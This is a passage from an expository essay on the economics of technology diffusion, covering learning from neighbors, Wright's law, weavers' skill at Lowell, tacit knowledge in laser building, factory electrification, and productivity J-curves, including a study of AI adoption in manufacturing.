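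Manuelli and Seshadri then built a model of farming in which nobody has anything to learn. Farmers can freely rent tractors, horses and land, and each year they choose the most profitable mix. Expected improvements discourage them from buying early, because a tractor bought today loses value when a better one comes out. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model produced an S-curve close to the real one. When they held wages at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and when they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall was severe. Treating a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one made farmers appear slow to adopt, and Manuelli and Seshadri think earlier studies made roughly that mistake.

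This is probably the best case on record that a technology can spread slowly without ignorance holding it back, though the test is weaker than it sounds. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test its predictions of that number. They averaged the inputs over five years, which they say partly makes up for leaving out the costs of adjusting. Horses also disappear too quickly in the model after 1940. The model takes the improvement of tractors as given. If manufacturers improved them by finding out what went wrong on early buyers' farms, the manufacturers' learning still set part of the pace.

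The diesel locomotive shows how hard it can be to choose between the two explanations. Mansfield used it as one of his examples of firms imitating each other, while Manuelli and Seshadri offer it as a second case like the tractor. An American manufacturer built the first one in 1924, but railroads did not switch in large numbers until the 1940s and 1950s. By then diesels had improved, and wages had risen for the larger crews that steam engines needed. Both accounts could be true, since a railroad might wait for a better engine and also watch how well diesels worked for its rivals.

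### Learning from neighbors

To show that people learn from each other, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that neighbors act alike because they have the same soil, weather or prices. The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry tried to do this in a 2010 study of farmers in southern Ghana who were taking up pineapple, then a new crop for them. They asked the farmers whom they went to for advice about farming, and tracked each farmer's fertilizer use and results from one planting to the next.

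Conley and Udry found that when one of a pineapple farmer's contacts did surprisingly well, the farmer moved toward the amount of fertilizer that the contact had used. The response came mainly from farmers who were new to pineapple and so had the most to learn. There was no such effect when they ran the same test on a crop that local farmers had long known how to grow. Shared weather or a shared buyer would presumably have affected that crop too, so the difference is good evidence of learning. But the evidence is more about how to grow pineapple than whether to grow it, so it is only indirectly relevant to adoption.

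Pascaline Dupas measured purchases directly in a field experiment in Kenya, published in 2014. Households received vouchers for a new kind of antimalarial bed net at randomly assigned prices, so chance partly determined how many of a family's neighbors got a net free or almost free. Families who had to pay were more likely to buy a net when more of the households around them had received a large subsidy. Some may have been copying their neighbors without learning anything about the net. But households that had received a large subsidy themselves were also willing to pay more for another net a year later, which suggests that experience with the nets had taught people something about their value.

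### Telling doubt from waiting

Few studies record when people first heard of a technology, though these dates help show what delayed adoption. If most people adopt soon after hearing of it, as the epidemic model assumes, then the delay came from a lack of information. The seven-year gap in Iowa between hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it rules out that explanation there. Small trials are a sign of doubt about the technology, because someone waiting only for a lower price has no reason to experiment in the meantime.

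Prices and wages provide another test. People who are waiting to adopt a technology should respond to changes in costs, whatever their neighbors are doing, and the tractor figures fit that pattern. Griliches tried a similar test for corn, using yearly changes in the price of corn, the price of seed and the recent advantage of hybrids to explain yearly changes in planting. The upward trend in planting was so strong that it left nothing significant for these factors to explain. The test was crude, but the result is what one would expect if farmers were gradually becoming convinced of something that had been profitable for some time.

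The early part of the curve can also help distinguish between explanations. Young proves that when people adopt on hearsay alone, percentage growth in the number of adopters must fall each year from the start, even if some people hear of the technology more readily than others. When people wait for evidence, percentage growth can rise for a while, because each new user adds to the evidence and each addition may win over more doubters than the last. Rising percentage growth is therefore a reason to reject simple word of mouth. It does not rule out the possibility that people were waiting for the cost to fall, since a cost that falls faster and faster would have the same effect.

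If, in year 5 of the table, everyone learned all there was to know about the technology, adoption in the epidemic model would jump at once from 10 percent to 100 percent. In the threshold model it would stay at 11 percent, because those who had not adopted were right not to. Better information could even delay a purchase if buyers learned that a much better machine was coming.

On Manuelli and Seshadri's account, farmers in 1930 would have bought about as many tractors even if they had known all about them. Iowa's corn farmers would have adopted hybrid corn sooner if they had known all about it, perhaps by several years, but only as far as the supply of seed allowed. Griliches quotes Ryan's judgment that in the early 1930s there was not enough hybrid seed for a large share of farmers to plant it. Much of the evidence about hybrids also did not exist yet, because someone had to grow each new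 one in local soil to find out what it would yield there, and Iowa has one corn harvest a year.

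## How skill builds with practice and passes between people

An Iowa farmer who decided to try hybrid corn could plant it much like ordinary corn. With many other technologies, users have more to learn. When American mills began to install power looms around 1815, hardly anyone in the country knew how to keep one running. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the improvement in cost, speed or quality that comes from practice in production.

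### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that whenever the total number of planes built doubled, the labor needed for each plane fell by about the same percentage. Researchers have since found similar curves in many industries. The usual formula is

cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of units built so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts it by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20 percent, roughly Wright's figure for aircraft, 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $107.

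If each doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by 20 percent, a factory making ten units a month gets that saving in the month it goes from its 10th unit to its 20th. Going from the 640th to the 1,280th takes more than five years, for the same percentage saving. Practice therefore cuts costs more and more slowly unless production keeps growing. Engineers also use this formula to estimate what a product will cost before anyone has mass-produced it. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

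*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers an explanation of the curve's shape. It defines experience as the set of situations in which a learner already knows what to do. If a job presents the same few situations, the learner soon masters them and stops improving. If many situations are rare, the learner keeps meeting new ones for years, which produces a long, slow curve like Wright's.

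Costs can follow Wright's law even if practice isn't what lowers them. Suppose a factory's output grows by 25 percent a year. Its total output to date then doubles about every three years, and with a b of 0.32 the law predicts that its costs will fall by about 7 percent a year. But better materials from outside suppliers could lower costs at the same rate, and the cost data would look the same. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two explanations are usually hard to tell apart, because total output to date rises smoothly even when yearly output jumps around. Lower costs can also raise output, since cheaper goods sell better.

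The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered weapons according to military need, largely regardless of cost. Experience seems to have accounted for about half of the fall in costs then, and a steady trend over time for the other half.

### Practice and investment

Economists in the 1950s had a similar problem explaining the growth of whole economies. Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Robert Solow and others had shown that the accumulation of machines explained only part of the rise in output over two centuries. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which they treated as rising with time. Kenneth Arrow objected in his 1962 article *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* that projecting a trend in this way was "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave governments nothing to act on.

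Arrow proposed that productivity rises because people solve the problems they meet in production. He measured experience by all the investment made so far, reasoning that each new machine changes the conditions of work and so gives people something new to learn. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which had no new investment for 15 years. Its output per hour of work still rose by almost 2 percent a year, or about a third in total. The case is good evidence that people learn from practice, but it fits badly with Arrow's measure, by which the workers at Horndal should have learned nothing.

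The Liberty ship became the standard example of learning by doing. American yards built these cargo vessels to a common design during the Second World War, and the labor hours needed for each one fell rapidly. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to account for the yards' investment in equipment, which earlier estimates had lacked data on. Part of the apparent learning was the effect of that investment, and some of the gain in speed came from building the ships less well. Workers and managers probably learned a good deal, but the fall in hours per ship overstates how much.

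### Power looms at Lowell

Weaving shows more clearly what workers learned, because one Massachusetts mill kept the same looms for decades. Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom in 1785. The economist James Bessen said in an interview, *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation* (Lee 2011), that mills took about twenty years to use it on any scale, and that knowledge of how to run it took about twenty more to become standard. William Gilmour, an English mechanic who had worked on looms, came to the United States in 1815 and spent a year or more building some. They did not work until a former loom operator told him the machines were fine but he was running them wrongly.

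A power loom did the weaving itself, but the weaver had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and clear jams. A loom that could weave four yards of cloth an hour produced only three if it stood idle a quarter of the time. New weavers might keep a loom running as little as 20 percent of the time. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, studied the payroll records of one room of 144 looms at the Lawrence Company in Lowell. The average weaver there tended 1.8 looms in 1835 and 3.4 in 1855, and each loom still produced almost as much cloth per hour. Output per weaver therefore rose by about 80 percent with essentially the same machines.

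The largest step came in 1842, when the company gave its weavers a third loom during a slump. Although most had plenty of experience with two looms, they could not keep up with three, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15 percent. The looms were back to their old speed about a year and a half later.

Harder work does not seem to explain the weavers' higher output. Their incentive to work hard was greatest in the first months after the change, when pay per piece was highest, but output did not clearly rise until early 1844. The machinery improvements Bessen found explain at most 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9 percent annual growth in output per weaver, and he attributes most of the rest to skill. He estimates the contribution of skill by subtracting the other causes, so this estimate would include anything the payroll records failed to capture. Over the whole century, when inventors greatly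 improved the loom, he credits skills learned on the job with a third to a half of technical change in weaving.

Not everyone accepts that skill was so important. Early in the twentieth century, mills in India, China and Japan used much the same looms as British mills but assigned each weaver far fewer of them. The economic historian Gregory Clark attributes the difference to how hard people worked, while Bessen thinks it was mostly due to learning. In the published version of his study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen still attributes much of the American growth to better workers, who spent less time watching the looms.

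Weavers could learn to run a third loom in about a year, but mills waited decades to teach them because of the cloth lost during training. A mill lost about 2,800 yards training a beginner on two looms and about 10,500 training one on three. It could recover that loss only if the weaver stayed, and most of the early weavers were young women from farms who left after a year or two. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) reports that these women were mostly literate and learned faster, but local residents, including illiterate Irish immigrants, stayed longer. As more residents took up mill work and cloth became cheaper relative to wages, the longer training became profitable.

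Weavers' wages stayed roughly flat from the 1820s to the 1860s. There were few mills, and a weaver trained at one could not easily find work at another. By the 1870s or 1880s almost all new hires already had weaving experience, so mills had to compete for them. The first weaving schools opened only after the Civil War. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, sees the same pattern among graphic designers. Design schools went on teaching print while employers wanted people who could design for the web and then for phones. The best designers taught themselves and earned much more, but the typical designer's pay hardly changed.

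### What the instructions leave out

Gilmour's trouble with the looms illustrates what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and a beginner who reads an explanation will still fall off.

To study how this kind of knowledge passes between physicists, the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defense laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had got one to work that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited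 or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved a person moving for a long period.

Collins later described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser's top electrode had to be connected to a large capacitor, which stores electric charge. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put this heavy object on the bench. The wire up to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

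The shape of the electrodes also caused trouble. One British laboratory received equations for the shape, got the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

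Some of this was ordinary rivalry. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gave enough detail to prove the work had been done but never enough for others to repeat it. Scientists answered questions from visiting researchers truthfully but might not volunteer anything more. In other cases the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

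Anyone who knows that the wire has to be short can write that down in a sentence. Collins (2001) therefore includes in tacit knowledge both know-how that nobody has yet put into words or diagrams and know-how that nobody can. Better instructions can reduce the first kind. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool. One American laboratory still began by telephoning the authors, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

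Contact between research groups can take a long time to arrange. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could match their results. A Glasgow group finally did after some of its members visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge, and suggests that scientists report how many attempts an experiment took before it worked, so that others know when to keep trying.

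### When experienced people leave

Know-how that passes only through personal contact can disappear if the people who have it leave before teaching it to others. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear weapons program had lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank. The program had kept few records when it last made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had since retired or left.

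Larger industries seem to forget much less. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found that the Liberty shipyards lost their know-how much more slowly than earlier researchers had estimated, and possibly not at all. *Piece rates and learning* examined the output of individual spinners in New England mills in about 1905. The spinners learned a great deal on the job and many soon left, but their leaving reduced the mills' output per worker only slightly. Mills could vary how many machines each spinner tended, so a beginner did not have to leave expensive equipment idle.

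A shipyard or a mill has many people doing similar work, so when one leaves, the others can train a replacement. The risk of losing a skill is probably greatest where only a few people know a process and production stops for longer than they stay in their jobs.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that innovation gets harder as the amount inventors must learn before they can add to their field grows. People can sell machines to one another, but each person is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate. As knowledge grows, people can study for longer or learn a narrower part of it. Those who specialize need colleagues who know the other parts.

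Jones looked for these responses in American patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Measure | What Jones counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Inventors whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35 | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Team size | Inventors named on each patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Specialization | How often people who invented alone changed fields between one patent and the next | Fell by about 6 percent per decade |

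Team size rose in all 36 technical fields Jones compared. The measure of specialization had a truncation problem like the one that affects adoption lags. Inventors are more likely to change fields after a long gap between patents, and records that end in 1999 contain few long gaps from the 1990s. Jones therefore compared only patents applied for within three years of each other. The data on inventors' ages are less certain because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

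Each trend could have another cause. Cheaper communication makes teams easier to run, for instance, and employers may ask for longer degrees than the work requires. Jones therefore also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents behind each new one as a measure of how much knowledge it built on. Where that number was larger, teams were larger and inventors changed fields less, a pattern that cheaper communication alone would not produce. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices.

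Age at first invention hardly differed between fields, averaging about 29 in most of them. Jones attributes this to career choice. Fewer people would enter a field that required several more years of study for the same income, so those who did would specialize more narrowly instead of studying longer. The age limits of 25 and 35 also push the averages together, although Jones got similar results with other limits.

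An increase of 0.66 years per decade would come to more than six years over a century, or about a sixth of the working life of someone who starts inventing at 29 and retires at 65. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) finds that innovators' productive period has been narrowing, and notes that the loss is worse if people are most able when young. Better textbooks and simpler theories can lighten the burden of learning, since a physics student today does not have to read Newton. In Jones's data, they did not lighten it enough to stop the trend.

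### What a population can remember

Human learning has three limits that slow the spread of technology. Each person has to learn a skill from the beginning. Much of that skill is not written down, and some of it cannot be, so learners need time with people who already have it. And when a person's career ends, their skill goes out of use. If a job takes ten years to master and people do it for forty, a quarter of a stable workforce is always learning, however old the trade is.

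A population can know far more than any one member and keep that knowledge after individual members die. Anthropologists sometimes call this a collective brain. In a review of a later book by Collins, Taber describes the similar idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society, whose members draw on it.

On this view, larger and better-connected populations should have more technology, partly because they lose less of it. If each apprentice has a 1 percent chance of becoming as good as the best canoe builder alive, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent with 50 apprentices and over 99 percent with 500. A small, isolated group may therefore gradually lose a difficult skill even though everyone tries to learn it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this argument to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia, seem to have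 stopped making bone tools and catching fish.

Larger populations also have more techniques to combine. Fast Company Middle East's *What AI needs to accelerate the way humans innovate* contrasts individual skill, which levels off, with technology, which keeps advancing as people combine different kinds of expertise. For example, the winning javelin throw at the 2024 Olympics was about 5 percent short of a record from 1996. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, though most of those pairs would be useless.

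Critics object that population size poorly explains the evidence from small societies. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits do not reliably grow with group size, and that the risk of running short of food often predicts toolkit size better. Tasmanians might have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Where larger populations do have more tools, the tools may have allowed those populations to grow.

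The objection is weaker for modern inventions that clearly needed several specialists, such as Jones's example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

Specialists also have to be willing to talk to each other. One of the seven British laser laboratories was well ahead and helped the rest. Among the other six, eight of the fifteen pairs did not know of each other's work on the laser when Collins first interviewed them. He told them who else was working on it, but none of them got in touch with each other.

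## How organizations rebuild work around a technology

A factory can have skilled workers and a better source of power and still gain little from them if its building and routines suit the old source. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in output came in the 1920s. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes what happened on the factory floor between those dates, relying mostly on reports by engineers who were there.

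### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most steam-powered factories, a single engine drove all the machines. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Other belts ran to the floors above through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped, and if the engine broke, the entire factory could stop.

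Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The change made sense there because the mill could get cheap electricity from a dam upriver. Steam was usually cheaper for large plants without such a source.

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used this system, called group drive, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. One department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power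 with belts from a central shaft.

The last step, unit drive, was to put a motor on each machine and take down the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With the ceiling clear, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the plant, and skylights could let in light and air. Roofs no longer had to support the shafting, so builders could make them lighter. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area.

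The coal savings that salesmen had promised turned out to be a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to present them at engineering meetings. But even a small part of such a gain would have been worth more than the savings on coal.

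### Why the old factories stayed

Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures include both group drive, where one motor runs several machines, and unit drive, where each machine has its own motor. Nobody counted unit drive separately, but Devine concludes from engineering debates, machine designs and the supply of electricity that it became the usual form only after the First World War.

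The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the delay happened mainly because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes the argument at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Suppose two manufacturers both know everything about electric power. The first owns an old factory that makes a product for $90 a unit in running costs. A new electric factory would lower those costs to $75, but the building and equipment would add $20 a unit, for a total of $95, so the first manufacturer should keep the old factory. The second has no factory and would have to pay the $20 for either kind. It should build the electric one, because the old design would cost $110 a unit in total.

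Real manufacturers behaved much like this. Electric utilities had trouble selling to firms that already generated their own power, and did better with firms putting up new buildings. Some old plants kept their line shafts for a very long time, and a shoe factory in Maine was still driving its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

Factories also had to wait for other industries. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machines to run from a belt, and in 1904 an engineer complained that the machines needed a complete redesign. Cheap electricity came later still. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought power from utilities for 57 percent of it. By then the utilities had installed large steam turbines and joined small local systems into bigger ones. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003)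 adds that this depended partly on politics, because utilities first had to escape regulation by individual towns.

Engineers were debating unit drive by 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected it to become standard for large tools, so ignorance of the basic idea explains little of the delay. Engineers knew much less about how to apply it in a particular plant. David pointed out that somebody had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and that few architects and engineers in the country had done this before. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering for free. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant.

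### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites figures that put growth in output per hour at about 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1972 and 0.8 percent between 1988 and 1996.

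David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, or electric generator, and that people in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about it. In 1900, about twenty years after Edison's lamp and first power stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. The computer was at a similar stage in 1990, about twenty years after the first microprocessor.

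The productivity gains from electricity arrived once more than half of factory power was electric. David showed with some algebra why a cost-saving technology should have its greatest effect on productivity growth only after that point. Suppose that a new method needs 30 percent fewer inputs for the same output, and that its share of output, s, follows a logistic curve. The average input per unit of output is then 1 − 0.3·s, and productivity grows at the rate

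0.3·(ds/dt)/(1 − 0.3·s)

The share s rises fastest when it is 50 percent. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks a little later, when s is about 54 percent.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital had been falling but began to rise in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were getting more from their floor space and machines. It tended to improve most in the industries that electrified most.

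Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labor cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that expensive labor and electric factories reinforced each other, because a breakdown or a careless worker could disrupt a fast, continuous flow of materials. They do not estimate how much of the surge would have happened without the rise in wages. The war may also have delayed new factories and so pushed some of the previous decade's gains into the 1920s.

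### How far the analogy goes

Critics of the analogy objected that computers were spreading much faster than electric motors had. Motors took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 percent to 38 percent of factory power, while David's own figures imply that computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services of business equipment. David replied that the comparison should include only the motors that drove machines on the factory floor. Their share grew by about 26 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly the rate for computers between 1979 and 1997. However, David had data on computers only up to 1992 and extrapolated the rest, and he warned that such matches were more likely than not to be coincidences.

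The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity ever had, so the timetable of electrification said little about how computers would spread. David cited an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electricity fell by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. But it fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, the period David considered most comparable, and that supports Triplett's objection. David's better reply was that the pace of electrification depended on how hard it was to change everything else in the factory, and cheaper power did little to make that easier.

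Offices used their first personal computers much as factories had used their first motors. Many large firms used them as simple terminals for an existing central mainframe computer and left work organized as before. Employees produced better-looking letters and more reports, but the office as a whole did not necessarily get more done.

American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that this made David look prescient. But growth slowed again after about 2004. David had written that electrification could explain why it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not be used to predict whether or when productivity would surge.

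### The first French cotton mills

Before machines invented in Britain in the 1760s and 1770s brought cotton spinning into mills, women spun cotton at home on wheels. The entrepreneurs who opened the first cotton-spinning mills in France therefore had no old factories to protect. Slow progress in those mills is better evidence that people did not know how to organize the work than it would be in an industry that already had factories.

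Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared mills in a French government survey of 1806 with those in a census of about 1840. The mills in both sources all used spinning machines, and no completely new type of machine spread in between, though inventors kept improving the existing ones. Output per worker still rose by about 127 percent. The paper reports this as 82 percent because it uses the difference between logarithms.

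Most of the increase came from the disappearance of very unproductive mills. Between 1806 and 1840, productivity, measured as output per worker, rose almost fourfold at the 10th percentile of mills but only about 1.4-fold at the 90th. Juhász and colleagues found that it rose by similar amounts at the bottom and the top among ironworks and paper mills, which had operated as plants for centuries and could fit new techniques into them.

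Early owners of cotton mills had a lot to learn. More than 60 percent were traders, bankers or commercial employees, mostly cloth merchants, and only about a tenth had been workers or mechanics. They had to decide where to put each machine in a building of several stories, how to power it and how to move cotton from one machine to the next. Cotton dust caught fire easily, and vibration from the machines could shake the walls apart. In Britain, builders copied the inventor Richard Arkwright's mills so closely that they repeated the poor ventilation, which was already a known problem.

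Mill owners also had to learn how to manage people who were used to working at home at their own pace. Many British mills at first punished small offenses harshly, and workers left in large numbers. The industry didn't settle until about 1830 on paying spinners more than the going wage so that they would want to keep their jobs. The first book on managing a cotton mill appeared in 1835.

Juhász and colleagues found that in 1806 newer cotton mills were more productive than older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the mills had mainly been learning to run the machines, the oldest should have done best, because they had the most practice. Mills near a highly productive one also did better, a pattern that did not appear in iron or paper, or in cotton by 1840. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from data on output, workers and machines rather than a comparison of floor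 plans, but it fits the view that good layouts and ways of managing were spreading from mill to mill.

Most of the worst mills closed rather than improved, and better ones opened, often in other buildings. An owner who had laid out a mill badly in 1800 through ignorance might have known by 1820 what was wrong with it. But rebuilding was expensive, and the owner could not get back the money already spent on the mill.

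### A better die that workers did not want

A firm may also leave a cheap and profitable technique unused because the people who would have to use it would be worse off. In a study published in 2017, David Atkin and four other economists ran an experiment on this among soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers called cutters use a metal die to stamp a standard ball's 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather. The economists designed a die that wasted less material by fitting the pentagons closer together, and gave it to randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to save money with it, but fifteen months later very few were using it.

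Most of the firms paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down at first, which reduced their earnings, while the savings on material went to the owners. Some cutters told the owners that the die was no good.

Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the die. At a random subset of them, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the die. Significantly more of these firms adopted it. The bonus was small compared with what a firm could save, so an owner who had known the die's value could have afforded it. Juhász and colleagues cite the study as a case of labor contracts holding back a technology. But the demonstration also let the owner see the die working, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the bonus from that of better information.

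### Investment that the accounts leave out

Retraining workers and redesigning a firm's procedures cost money now and pay off later, as a new machine does. Economists call this intangible investment. It can far exceed spending on equipment. David reports that owning a personal computer may cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because of the time employees spend learning to use it. National accounts include the wages of the people who redesign the work, but mostly do not count the new design as part of the firm's output.

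In a 2021 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this omission distorts measured productivity. Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of labor a week to make 100 units of its product. For three years it spends 10 of those hours redesigning its work, so it makes only 90 units a week. Each year's effort creates an asset worth the output the firm gave up that year, which was 10 units a week. When the new system starts in the fourth year, the firm has three of these assets, together worth a year's output at 30 units a week. They return 20 percent of that value each year, or 6 extra units a week.

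| Period | Units made per week | Redesign work, valued in units | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 4 onward | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 percent and then rises to 6 percent above where it began, following roughly a J shape. The last column counts the redesign as output while the firm is producing it, and as an input worth 6 units a week once the firm is using it. Productivity measured this way never changes. The firm does produce 6 extra units a week, but they are the return on an investment that the usual statistics leave out. If the redesign had returned more than 20 percent, productivity in the last column would have risen too.

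Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the size of these investments in the United States. Investors value a firm with a lot of software at much more than the software cost, and the difference could be the value of the accompanying training and procedures. After adding such assets for computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure. The estimate depends heavily on this interpretation of stock prices, and firms with a lot of software may also be valuable because they face little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

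A dip in productivity is weak evidence that a surge will follow. In the first three years of the table, a firm building a useful system would have the same figures as one wasting a tenth of its time. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow firms long enough to see whether the gains arrive.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied AI adoption in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of firms for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI had productivity about 1.3 percentage points lower in the short run. After correcting for the fact that firms expecting large benefits tend to adopt first, they estimated a loss of around 60 percentage points. A loss that large is hard to believe for a typical factory, and may reflect a minority that adoption badly disrupted. Firms that had adopted before 2017 grew faster afterwards, as predicted by the J-curve, in which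 productivity falls before it rises, but this result covers only firms that survived.

Older firms lost the most. Some of them had dropped established routines for managing production, which accounted for about a third of the losses at older plants. Adopters also had more half-finished goods on hand. These are real losses from disruption, so assets that statisticians failed to count explain at most part of the dip in manufacturing. The study predates the widespread use of chatbots and concerns industrial uses of AI, which often must fit into a physical production line.

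### What better knowledge would have changed

Countries that electrified their factories later could copy designs American firms had already worked out. In Britain, those designs were of limited use until the national grid could deliver cheap power. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because a follower does not have to repeat the pioneer's mistakes.

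Japan had designs to copy and less old equipment to replace. Many of its small weaving workshops could never afford steam and went straight from hand looms to power looms with electric motors. By 1930 Japanese factories had moved further toward electric power than American ones, according to a history that David and Wright cite.

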